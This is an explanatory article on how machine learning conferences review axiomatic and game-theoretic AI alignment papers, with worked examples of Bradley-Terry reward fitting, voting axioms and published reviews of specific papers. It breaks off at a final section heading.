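# How machine learning conferences have received axiomatic and game-theoretic papers on AI alignment

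## What these papers prove and how conferences judge them

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Much of the research consists of training models and measuring what they do, but some researchers use older mathematics. Some use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Others use game theory, the study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Both groups tend to write theory-first papers, whose main contribution is a theorem, an axiom or a formal model, with experiments absent or secondary.

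Researchers who write axiomatic and game-theoretic papers on AI alignment often submit to the same three annual conferences as other machine learning researchers: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). These conferences review theorems and experiments in much the same way.

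### Fitting one score to people who disagree

Many of these papers start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the area and describes the usual steps. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a function that scores each output, to these choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

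The standard way to turn pairwise picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded picks most probable.

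This approach treats differences between annotators as noise around one shared opinion. That is a fair assumption when they are looking for arithmetic errors, but not when they want different things, for instance when some want blunt medical advice and others want gentle advice. There is then no shared opinion to recover, so fitting a single score requires some way of settling the disagreement. Under idealised conditions, Bradley-Terry fitting settles it with a voting rule called the Borda count.

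For example, suppose five annotators compare responses A, B and C. Three rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. In majority votes on each pair, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0.

The Borda count picks a different winner. It scores an option by how many others each voter ranks below it:

| Response | From the three who rank A, B, C | From the two who rank B, C, A | Borda score |
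|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |

When all pairs are compared equally often and each response can take any score, the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, A second and C last, which is the Borda order. With C's score set at zero, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A.

The fitted scores must rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its average win rate in the data. If it didn't, a small change to that response's score would improve the fit. In the data, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C. The fitted scores imply 42% and 78%, which are both wrong but still average 60%. The average win rate is the Borda score as a share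 of the maximum (A has 6 points out of a possible 10, B has 7 and C has 2). Since a higher fitted score always means a higher predicted average, the two orders must match. Real reward models are trained on only a sparse sample of pairs and can't score each response independently, so the theorem describes a limiting case.

Seemingly technical choices can change the winner. Many developers replace the split vote on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, that turns the method into Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, and A comes first again. The set of options matters too. If C is only a paraphrase of B that all five annotators find slightly worse, B leads under Borda only because C was included. Without C, A would beat B by 3 to 2 under Borda as well. The survey covers a proof that standard Bradley-Terry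 fitting is sensitive to near-duplicates, and a reweighted version that is not, though it requires first choosing a measure of how similar two responses are.

Researchers state such results in terms of axioms. An axiom here is a property that they require of a method for combining preferences. Two of them matter most for what follows:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, the method ranks A above B. (The survey also calls this unanimity.)
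- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's pairwise verdicts form a consistent ranking, the method returns that ranking.

In the example, the fit satisfies the first axiom, since all five annotators prefer B to C and B scores higher. It violates the second, because the majority verdicts give the ranking A, B, C and the fit gives B, A, C. Majority verdicts don't always form a ranking, since A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The second axiom doesn't apply in that case.

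It is debatable whether the violation is a defect. Two of the five annotators rank A last, and none rank B last. Borda favours broadly acceptable options, which its critics call bland. Pareto optimality is much harder to give up, and the unrestricted fit satisfies it. But Pareto optimality can fail when the score must be a simple function of a response's features, a setting known as linear social choice.

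Game theorists often don't use the score. They treat training as a game in which two players each offer a response, and the player whose response annotators prefer wins. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the example, both players would offer A. Other papers use mechanism design, which means designing rules that lead self-interested participants to a good outcome, often by making truthful reports their best choice.

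None of these arguments needs a trained model, which affects what reviewers can dispute. In announcing their submission policies for 2027, the organisers of ICLR call correctness mostly objective and significance "entirely subjective". Reviewers can judge whether a theorem is true by checking its proof, so much of the argument over a theory-first paper is likely to be about whether a machine learning audience should care about the result.

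### From submission to decision

The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) describes the process for the main track, which publishes ordinary full research papers. Authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages and can put proofs in an appendix that does not count toward the limit. Reviewers do not have to read the supplementary material, and ICLR has the same rule for appendices, so a paper's central proof may be in pages that no reviewer is required to read.

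Each paper normally gets at least three reviewers. On the 2026 NeurIPS form, they rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give an overall score from 1 to 6. They take into account the contribution type that the authors choose, and theory is a new option that year. Two details of the form matter for papers without experiments. The standard example of a reason to reject a technically solid paper is "limited evaluation". The description of a confidence score of 3 out of 5 includes not having checked the mathematics carefully, so a favourable review is not always evidence that someone verified the proof.

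The area chair is the senior reviewer who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. Area chairs summarise the reviews and explain their recommendation in a meta-review. At NeurIPS in 2026, they write a first version before the authors respond, listing what would have to change for the paper to be accepted. NeurIPS also asks them to correct for prejudice against unfashionable subjects and reminds them that not all papers need extensive computational experiments. The reminder suggests that the organisers have seen reviewers ask for unnecessary experiments, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

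Authors then reply to the reviews. At NeurIPS they have 10,000 characters per review and can report new results, but they can't revise the paper, and the original submission remains the basis for the decision. ICML also ruled out revised submissions in its 2025 peer-review FAQ. ICLR lets authors upload new versions during the discussion, so a theorist can add an experiment to the paper while the reviewers who asked for it are still deliberating.

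The reviewers and area chair then confer without the authors, the area chair writes the final meta-review, and a senior area chair checks it for consistency with other decisions. The program chairs, who run the process, make the final decision. Scores guide these decisions but don't determine them. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the program chairs describe accepting papers that area chairs had defended against the reviewers, and rejecting highly rated papers after an area chair found a serious problem late in the process. They also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. So a published score that rises after the authors' reply doesn't always mean the reply persuaded the reviewer.

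The main track that year received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. ICLR (2026), in a retrospective on its 2026 reviewing, reported 5,355 acceptances out of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. The ICLR total includes 5,042 papers that their authors withdrew. ICLR accepted about 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision.

The recorded scores for ICLR 2026 don't show whether authors' replies changed reviewers' minds. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. The organisers reset all scores to their values before the authors had replied, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how each discussion would have ended.

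### Which reviews anyone can read

| Conference | Reviews of accepted papers | Reviews of rejected papers | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Public | Public only if the authors opt in | The rule in 2021 and again in 2026 |
| ICML | Public | Public only if the authors opt in | New in 2025 |
| ICLR | Public | Public, as are those of withdrawn papers | 2017 onward |

The 2021 entry for NeurIPS comes from *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), written by the 2021 program chairs. That was the first year NeurIPS ran its entire review process on OpenReview. Under the 2026 rules, authors whose paper is rejected have two weeks to opt in to having it appear under their names and marked as rejected, which gives them little reason to do so. ICML described its release of reviews as new in 2025, so a paper from ICML 2024 has no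 reviews published under this rule.

ICLR is the exception. *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset* (Sun, Shen and van der Schaar, 2025) counts more than 36,000 public ICLR threads from 2017 to 2025, covering both accepted and rejected papers. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) analyses a similar collection of 11,213 accepted, 17,426 rejected and 7,474 withdrawn papers, so more than two thirds were not accepted.

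The public reviews from NeurIPS and ICML are mostly of accepted papers. They can show what reviewers liked about a theorem and which objections a paper survived, but not how often the same objections led to rejection for other papers. The few rejected papers with public reviews don't fill this gap, because their authors chose to make the reviews public. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, tried to check a finding about ICLR against the opt-in sample from NeurIPS 2024, but judged the sample too skewed by selection to support a conclusion.

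### What happens when two committees review the same paper

Even a complete record of conference decisions would be noisy, because the decisions themselves are. NeurIPS has measured this noise in two experiments. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first, which they ran as program chairs in 2014, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They had two separate committees review the same set of about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers in the final comparison, or 25.9%.

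Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021, when the conference received 9,122 submissions. They picked 10% of the papers at random. For each one, they recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random into two committees, each with its own copy of the paper. The authors knew about both copies and had to answer both sets of reviews, but the committees didn't know that a second copy existed. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw.

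By the time the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still in the running. The two committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23.0%. Had both accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed about 35.1%, so the reviewing did a good deal better than a lottery, though it was a long way from agreement. For individual papers the results were starker:

- Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.
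- Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted 14.9%.
- One committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25. They had 3 in common.
- On 24 papers each committee was unanimous, and the two reached opposite verdicts.

Many of these disagreements were mild. The 23.0% falls to 16.0% if a paper counts as consistent when an area chair had marked the decision as one that could go the other way. The organisers later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of their responses, the chairs said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real dispute. They conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%. In some cases, though, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

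Some authors in the experiment put their effort into the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy. This may explain why the duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate than the rest (22.7% against 25.8%), and it may have skewed the disagreement figure somewhat.

That was five years ago, and no conference seems to have published a comparable experiment since. More recent estimates use ordinary review data. Huang, an independent researcher, used public ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much of the variation came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. The study is a preprint, and its model underestimated disagreement in its main test. For the 2021 NeurIPS papers that authors hadn't withdrawn,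 it predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per committee, compared with 26.6% in the experiment, so the ICLR estimates may also be a little low.

Independent reviewers often disagree about which of two papers is better. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that they agreed 61.0% of the time across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

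Acceptance rates also vary by topic among papers with the same average score. Xu and colleagues compared such papers at ICLR. In 2026, among papers scoring about 5.0, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by around 6 percentage points, and topics near the top and bottom of the range differed by about 15. The data can't show whether area chairs were correcting for harsh reviewers, using other information or letting their standards drift. It would therefore be a mistake to infer prejudice because a social choice paper was rejected with a 5 while a paper on language model agents was accepted with the same score.

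All this limits what anyone can learn about a conference from the fate of one paper. Suppose a conference accepts 25% of papers in general, and the question is whether it accepts only 15% of theory-first papers, which would be a severe handicap. A theory-first paper has an 85% chance of rejection if the handicap exists and a 75% chance if it doesn't, so one rejection should raise the odds of a handicap by a factor of only about 1.13. Five independent rejections in a row would not quite double the odds. A single acceptance is more informative, but it lowers the odds only by a factor of about 1.7, and another committee might well have rejected the same paper. The text of the reviews is better evidence than the verdict, particularly where reviewers of different papers independently raise the same objection.

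## The published reviews of a 2020 NeurIPS paper on voting axioms

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) studied the kind of statistical fitting that produces reward models, but its examples were kidney exchange and food donation, not language models. In the kidney project, researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two patients should receive a kidney. They pooled the answers, fitted a single Bradley-Terry model and used its ranking to help a matching algorithm prioritise patients. RLHF usually pools annotators' answers in the same way. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) later applied the axiomatic approach to RLHF.

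NeurIPS accepted the 2020 paper and published its four reviews, the authors' reply and the meta-review, so readers can compare each objection with the reply.

### Two axioms satisfied and two violated

The theorems cover a family of models that includes Bradley-Terry. Each alternative x has a score β(x), and the probability that x beats y in a comparison is

P(x over y) = F(β(x) − β(y))

Here F is a function that rises from 0 to 1, with F(d) + F(−d) = 1. The logistic function gives Bradley-Terry, and the cumulative normal distribution gives an older model called Thurstone–Mosteller. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the standard fitting procedure, called maximum likelihood, against four axioms:

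| Axiom | Requirement | Result | Conditions on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | An alternative that dominates another in the data scores at least as high | Satisfied | Strictly increasing |
| Monotonicity | Extra wins for a over b never lower a, or raise b, relative to any alternative | Satisfied | Strictly increasing, log-concave, differentiable |
| Pairwise majority consistency | The scores follow the majority ranking if there is one | Violated | Strictly increasing, strictly log-concave, differentiable |
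| Separability | If two datasets each put a above b, so does the combined dataset | Violated | Strictly increasing, strictly log-concave, differentiable |

A function is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upward. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller meet all the conditions in the table, so both satisfy the first two axioms and violate the last two on some datasets.

The authors consider monotonicity their main result. Its proof is long, but the case of three alternatives is manageable. If a's score is fixed at zero and a gains some wins over b, the best-fitting score for b falls. The new comparisons don't involve c, so c's best-fitting score changes only because b's does. Log-concavity ensures that both scores move in the same direction, so a gains on both b and c.

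Bradley-Terry scoring can violate majority consistency even on a small dataset. Suppose a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c, which puts b first. The two narrow results alone would place b and c level, about 0.4 points below a, while the lopsided result alone would place b 2.3 points above c. The scores that best fit all three results together place b above a.

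Lopsided results also break separability. In one dataset, a beats c by 6 to 4 and c beats b by 100 to 1. In another, a beats c by 6 to 4 and b beats a by 100 to 1. Each dataset puts a above c. Combined, they give the order c, b, a, because a's 12-to-8 lead over c is much weaker than either of the 100-to-1 results. The authors call this behaviour "perfectly sensible" and treat separability as too strong a demand.

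Noothigattu and colleagues also estimated how common the violations are with three alternatives. They sampled uniformly from datasets with a clear majority ranking and found that Bradley–Terry fitting contradicted that ranking in 16.6% of cases and Thurstone–Mosteller in 17.8%. Thurstone–Mosteller violated separability for about 1.5% of pairs of datasets. Real annotators don't produce uniformly distributed data, so the rates in practice could differ considerably.

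### The four reviews and the authors' replies

NeurIPS published the reviews without scores, but Reviewer 4 mentioned raising their score from 4 to 6. On the ten-point scale in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), 4 meant rejection and 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold.

Reviewer 4 welcomed the link between voting theory and the statistics of choice but complained about credit and definitions. The paper includes lemmas giving conditions under which a best-fitting set of scores exists and is unique, and the reviewer pointed out that Ford had published such a condition in 1957. In the *Author Response*, the authors conceded this and added that Ford had rediscovered work Zermelo published in the 1920s. They wrote that they had never counted the lemmas among their contributions and needed them only to prove the main theorems. The published paper credits both men, along with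 a 2018 ICML paper that covers the general case.

The same reviewer found a gap in the Pareto theorem. If an alternative wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so no best-fitting scores exist. The authors agreed to make the definition conditional on such scores existing.

Reviewer 4 also disputed the description of monotonicity as a "participation incentive". They gave the example of Elo ratings, which use a similar model to rank chess players. If a game involves more luck than the model assumes, a player rated 2000 can expect to lose points by playing someone rated 100. The authors answered that they were thinking of voters rather than competitors. They argued that a voter who reports preferring a to b can be sure that the result will move closer to that opinion.

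That is true of a and b, but the guarantee doesn't extend to other pairs. In one of the paper's own plots, adding comparisons between two alternatives makes two others swap places. A voter who answers honestly about one pair could therefore get a result they like less on another. Reviewer 4 didn't pursue this and cited the replies about Ford and about participation as reasons for the higher score. Given those reasons, the reviewer was more likely persuaded than just trying to end the exchange, as reviewers sometimes do.

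Reviewers 1 and 4 independently thought the Pareto condition too narrow. It applies to a and b only if a beats b more often than it loses, beats every other alternative more often than b does, and loses to every other alternative less often than b does. The condition compares raw counts, which can mislead when some pairs come up more often than others. In Reviewer 4's example, a wins 99 of 100 comparisons with x, while b wins only 10,000 of 100,000. Although a is clearly stronger, b has more wins over x, so the condition does not apply. The authors replied that normalising the counts might allow a broader condition, though it could do harm on other examples. They told Reviewer 1 that they had designed the condition for pooled data from people who all prefer a to b. The published paper keeps the narrow condition, so its Pareto result is weaker than the name suggests when some pairs appear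 more often than others.

Reviewer 1's other objections were mathematical too:

- The proofs of the two negative results used only three alternatives. The authors replied that the counterexamples extend easily to more.
- The proofs seemed to alter the number of comparisons by fractions. The authors replied that they could choose rational fractions and multiply all the counts until they were whole numbers.
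- The paper assumed that raising one person's score for a would produce more wins for a over every other alternative, which the reviewer found unrealistic. The authors pointed to their assumption that all pairs come up equally often. A higher score for a then makes extra wins likely against each opponent.

Reviewer 2 was the most enthusiastic and described the axiomatic approach as "very relevant in the current research climate". They asked whether a random utility model could itself generate data that violate majority consistency, and which Bradley-Terry parameters would make this likely. The authors replied that this was very unlikely. With enough comparisons from a single such model, the Pareto condition will probably hold for every pair, and the fitted scores will then follow the majority. A violation in a large dataset therefore suggests that no single model generated the comparisons,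 as can happen when the dataset pools people who disagree. This exchange is the most relevant to alignment because later authors worry about disagreement between annotators.

Reviewer 2 also asked whether any other method satisfies the two axioms that maximum likelihood fitting violates. The authors answered that no method can satisfy both, because every separable method is a variant of a rule that scores each alternative by its wins minus its losses. In the majority example above, that rule gives a 2 points, b 8 and c −10, so it also puts b first. The authors didn't recommend the rule. In the first dataset of the separability example, it gives c 97 points and a only 2, even though a beat c, because c has so many wins over b. The main text of the published paper doesn't include this argument, only an analogy with voting on complete rankings.

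Reviewer 3 called the problem "elegant and important", but thought the analysis followed a standard pattern and covered only an existing method. They wanted an example of monotonicity failing when F is not log-concave, and Reviewer 4 made a similar request. The authors agreed that such an example would be desirable but said it would be difficult to provide. Without log-concavity, it is hard to tell whether the best fit is unique, and standard convex optimisation no longer finds it.

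Reviewer 3 also wrote that the work "is not that closely related to the NeurIPS community". This was a legitimate objection under the 2020 guidelines, which listed relevance to the community among the typical criteria. They also recognised theoretical contributions and "bridge papers" that connect separate fields. The authors didn't address the objection in their reply, but Reviewer 3 still leaned towards acceptance.

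None of the reviewers asked for a test on real data. Reviewer 1 came closest, asking what percentage of datasets violate the last two axioms and saying the authors could answer "either experimentally or theoretically". The published paper gives such percentages, but they may not have been a response to the question, since the authors' reply doesn't mention them and an earlier version already includes them. But the reviewers may have read a different version, since a lemma has a different number in Reviewer 4's comments.

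The reviewers paid more attention to definitions than to proofs. Reviewer 1 "only glanced through" the proofs in the appendix, and Reviewer 2 skimmed them. No reviewer claimed to have checked the full proof of monotonicity, and neither the 2020 rules nor the 2026 rules required reviewers to do so.

In a two-sentence meta-review, the area chair recommended acceptance, wrote that the authors had adequately addressed the major concerns and encouraged them to consider the reviewers' points in the final version. Under NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), area chairs were supposed to explain in a meta-review how the reviews, reply and discussion led to the decision. This one doesn't name any concerns, so it's unclear whether the area chair rejected Reviewer 3's doubt about relevance, considered it minor or gave it no thought.

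### A game between a human and a robot

Four years earlier, the same conference, then abbreviated NIPS, had accepted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot must learn about θ from the human's actions, which gives the human a reason to teach it.

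The first theorem turns any such game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see θ. Some optimal pair of strategies therefore depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's beliefs about θ. Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals by assuming that the person acts optimally for the task at hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that acting this way can be a poor choice for the human when a robot is learning from the demonstration.

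In their example, a human makes two items in any combination of paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples and earns 1.02. The robot, expecting this kind of behaviour, concludes that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25, the average of that range, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the human earns 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that the two items are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

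The paper also includes a simulation in which a robot learned to navigate a grid from one demonstration, with a program playing the human. Across 500 random sets of reward parameters, demonstrations designed to teach did better on all three measures than demonstrations that simply maximised reward.

NIPS published four reviews of this paper, without scores, an authors' reply or a meta-review. All four reviewers reported that they had read everything and understood it reasonably well. Their main objections were different from those of 2020:

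| Reviewer | What they valued | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A novel and potentially useful model | No experiment on real data; the counterexample may depend on the human and robot having different abilities |
| 2 | A general framework and the insight about teaching | Imprecise exposition; "hand wavy" proofs; theory that seemed straightforward |
| 3 | A novel model with possible practical impact | Theory that was not especially deep; too little motivation from real situations |
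| 4 | An interesting problem and clear writing | Doubtful novelty and technical quality; one proof either wrong or unclear, another unsound |

Reviewer 1 considered it "important to have real experimental result" to show that the method works in practice. Reviewer 3 wanted realistic scenarios rather than data. They thought the theorems weren't deep, so the paper's value depended mainly on how realistic and important the model was. The axioms paper faced less of this pressure, perhaps because its authors analysed a method that others already used and didn't have to show that anyone would want it.

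The objections to the proofs were more serious than any in 2020. Reviewer 4 thought that a step in the proof of the first theorem contradicted the paper's own definition of the planner's actions, but the conference still accepted the paper. Without the authors' reply, it isn't clear whether the step was wrong, badly worded or misread, or whether the authors fixed it before publication.

Reviewers 2 and 3 questioned the use of Nash equilibrium. Reviewer 2 thought it a poor fit for a cooperative game, and Reviewer 3 noted that a game can have several equilibria with different values to the players. The current text mostly refers to optimal pairs of strategies. It includes the caveat that a real human and robot would have to coordinate on one such pair, and leaves that problem to future work.

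Later work confirmed some of the doubts about practicality. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the number of possible actions in the earlier approach's planning problem grew exponentially with the number of reward parameters. They removed this factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational, which let them solve larger problems. They also kept the basic game, so the model that Reviewer 3 had considered the paper's main contribution proved useful to other research.

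### What reviews of accepted papers can show

The two sets of reviews show that theory-first papers can be accepted despite several kinds of objection. The conference accepted one paper that a reviewer considered marginal to its community, and another whose theorems two reviewers found unremarkable and whose proofs a third thought faulty. It is hard to tell from the reviews which strengths led to acceptance, because one meta-review gives no specific reasons and the other isn't public.

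The age of the reviews also matters. None of the eight reviewers mentioned language models, and none of the 2016 reviewers discussed value alignment, although that paper's abstract presents its game as a formal definition of the problem. An author who submits similar work today can answer Reviewer 3's doubt about relevance by pointing to RLHF. But a reviewer who accepts that answer could reasonably ask for a test of the theorem on a trained reward model, which no reviewer asked of Noothigattu and colleagues.

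## Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback at NeurIPS 2024

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, by Ge and colleagues, appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024 as a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. The paper is about RLHF from the first line and contains no experiments, although an author who points to RLHF to answer doubts about relevance may then be asked for a test on a trained model.

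Like its 2020 forerunner, the paper examines which axioms the standard procedure, Bradley-Terry fitting, satisfies. The 2020 paper found that it satisfies Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues show that it can violate even that axiom when the score has to be a linear function of a response's features.

### Rankings that a linear reward cannot produce

The 2020 model gave each alternative its own score, which the fit could raise or lower freely. A reward model can't work that way, because it must also score responses that no annotator has seen. Ge and colleagues therefore describe each response, together with its prompt, by a list of d numbers called a feature vector. A linear reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

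r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

The weights θ are the same for every response, so choosing a reward means choosing d weights.

This rules out most rankings. If the only feature is length, a linear reward can rank responses from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest, which is two of the six possible orders for three responses. With two features, six responses can appear in at most 30 of their 720 possible orders. The authors call a ranking feasible if some set of weights produces it. They use the term "linear social choice" for the problem of combining people's rankings into a feasible one. They assume that each annotator's own ranking is feasible, though the weights that produce it may differ from person to person.

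The linearity assumption has some basis in how reward models are built. A typical reward model computes features with a large neural network, then takes a weighted sum of them in its last layer. If the features stay fixed, the reward is linear in them. Engineers often adjust the features during training too, and the theorems don't cover that case.

Pareto optimality applies unchanged in this setting. Pairwise majority consistency applies only if the majority's ranking is feasible, since a rule can't return a ranking that no weights produce. The majority's ranking is sometimes infeasible, even though every annotator's own ranking is feasible.

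### How the best fit overrules a unanimous preference

The main theorem covers rules the authors call loss-based. For every annotator who prefers a to b, such a rule adds a penalty ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), and it picks the weights with the lowest total penalty. Bradley-Terry fitting uses ℓ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). The authors prove that a loss-based rule violates both axioms on some data if ℓ can fall below its value at zero and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. The hinge and exponential losses, two other common choices, meet these conditions.

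The proof uses six responses, three originals and a near-copy of each. The table gives a version for Bradley-Terry with five annotators, in which the two features stand for bluntness and detail. Three annotators like bluntness (weight 1) and care a lot about detail (weight 3). The other two dislike bluntness (weight −1) and are indifferent to detail (weight 0).

| Response | Bluntness | Detail | Score for the three | Score for the two | Fitted score |
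|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All five annotators prefer C′ to C, two because it is gentler and three because it has slightly more detail. But the fitted reward ranks C above C′, which violates Pareto optimality. It also violates majority consistency, because the ranking shared by those three annotators is the majority ranking and is feasible.

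This happens because the annotators report which response they prefer but not why. The three care mostly about detail, but the data reflect this mainly through wins for A and B over C, which bluntness explains equally well. In the best fit, bluntness has a weight of 0.22 and detail has a weight of 0.09, so C′ loses more for being gentler than it gains for its extra detail. Putting C′ first would require a weight on detail more than twice the weight on bluntness, which would worsen the match with the other 14 pairs, on which the annotators split 3 to 2. Since C and C′ are almost identical, ranking them in the wrong order worsens the fit very little. If each response had its own score, the score for C′ could be raised without changing the others.

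For other losses, the proof adjusts the size of the majority and the amount of extra detail in C′, then makes the copies increasingly similar to the originals. In the limit, the total penalty is four times the penalty on A, B and C alone, plus a constant, so the three originals determine the weights and the unanimous preference has no influence.

Every annotator compares every pair in this example, so uneven data can't cause the violation. The 2020 counterexamples to majority consistency, by contrast, relied on some pairs coming up more often than others. The theorem doesn't establish how often violations occur, though, and an example with near-copies could be unusual.

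### A rule that satisfies both axioms

"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" first presents a small repair, counting only the majority preference on each pair. This restores majority consistency for any nondecreasing loss that can fall below its value at zero. It does not restore Pareto optimality, and the paper proves that no linear rule using only majority preferences satisfies it.

That proof starts from majority verdicts that form a ranking no weights can produce, so any feasible ranking reverses at least one of them. A rule that uses only the verdicts treats a 3-to-2 majority the same as a unanimous one. For every ranking the rule might return, there is a set of annotators who produce the same majority verdicts and unanimously hold a preference that the ranking reverses.

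Their own rule therefore uses unanimous preferences as well. They call it leximax Copeland subject to PO, or LCPO, and it works as follows:

1. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority.
2. Allow only rankings that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Put first the response with the highest Copeland score that some set of weights can put first.
4. Fill the second place in the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continue to the end.

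LCPO can always return a ranking, because each annotator's own ranking is feasible and respects all unanimous preferences. It satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency, majority consistency (a response that most annotators rank first comes first) and winner monotonicity (the winner still wins if an annotator moves it up). In the example, it returns exactly the ranking of the three annotators. This ranking matches the preferences of the two who put A last only on C′ and C, where all the annotators agree, so anyone who thinks a large minority should have more influence may not see LCPO as an improvement.

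LCPO needs only the majority preference for each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings. "Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" suggests estimating these from a sample. Majorities are easier to estimate than unanimity, because a sixth annotator might disagree even if the first five agree.

The rule also violates ranking separability, a weaker version of the separability axiom from 2020. Ranking separability requires that if two datasets each lead to the same complete ranking, the combined dataset does too. "Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" also considers a linear version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements with the annotators. This version satisfies ranking separability but violates Pareto optimality, and enforcing Pareto optimality makes it violate ranking separability. The paper leaves open which sets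 of axioms a linear rule can satisfy together.

### A spotlight without experiments

"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" contains no experiments. In the checklist that NeurIPS prints with each paper, the authors answered "NA", which on this form means that a paper has no experiments, to all five questions about reproducibility, data and code, experimental settings, statistical significance and computing resources. In the discussion section, they describe their results as theoretical and explain that their goal was to offer a way of comparing existing RLHF methods, not to outperform them.

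At least one NeurIPS committee gave a spotlight to an alignment paper that consisted entirely of theorems. A search of OpenReview found neither the paper's reviews nor its meta-review, so the committee's reasons are unknown, as is whether any reviewer asked for experiments. The spotlight is also weak evidence of what reviewers in general favour, since the paired committees in the 2021 experiment seldom singled out the same papers.

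Peer review doesn't seem to have changed the paper's claims. Ge and colleagues posted a first version in May 2024 and a second in November. From the abstract to the opening of the main proof, the two match almost word for word, with the same axioms, model and main theorem. In the November version, they still described their work as running "from September 2023 until May 2024". If reviewers prompted changes, they were in later proofs or the appendices.

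Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the main proof uses an incorrect set of weights. The published paper gives the larger group of annotators weights of 1 and 1, but these put C above C′, so the supposedly unanimous preference isn't unanimous. Using the weights in the table, 1 and 3, corrects the mistake, and the theorem stands. The error was not corrected in review, even though it is in the main text of a spotlight paper and checking the proof doesn't require advanced mathematics.

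### Whether RLHF already respects majorities

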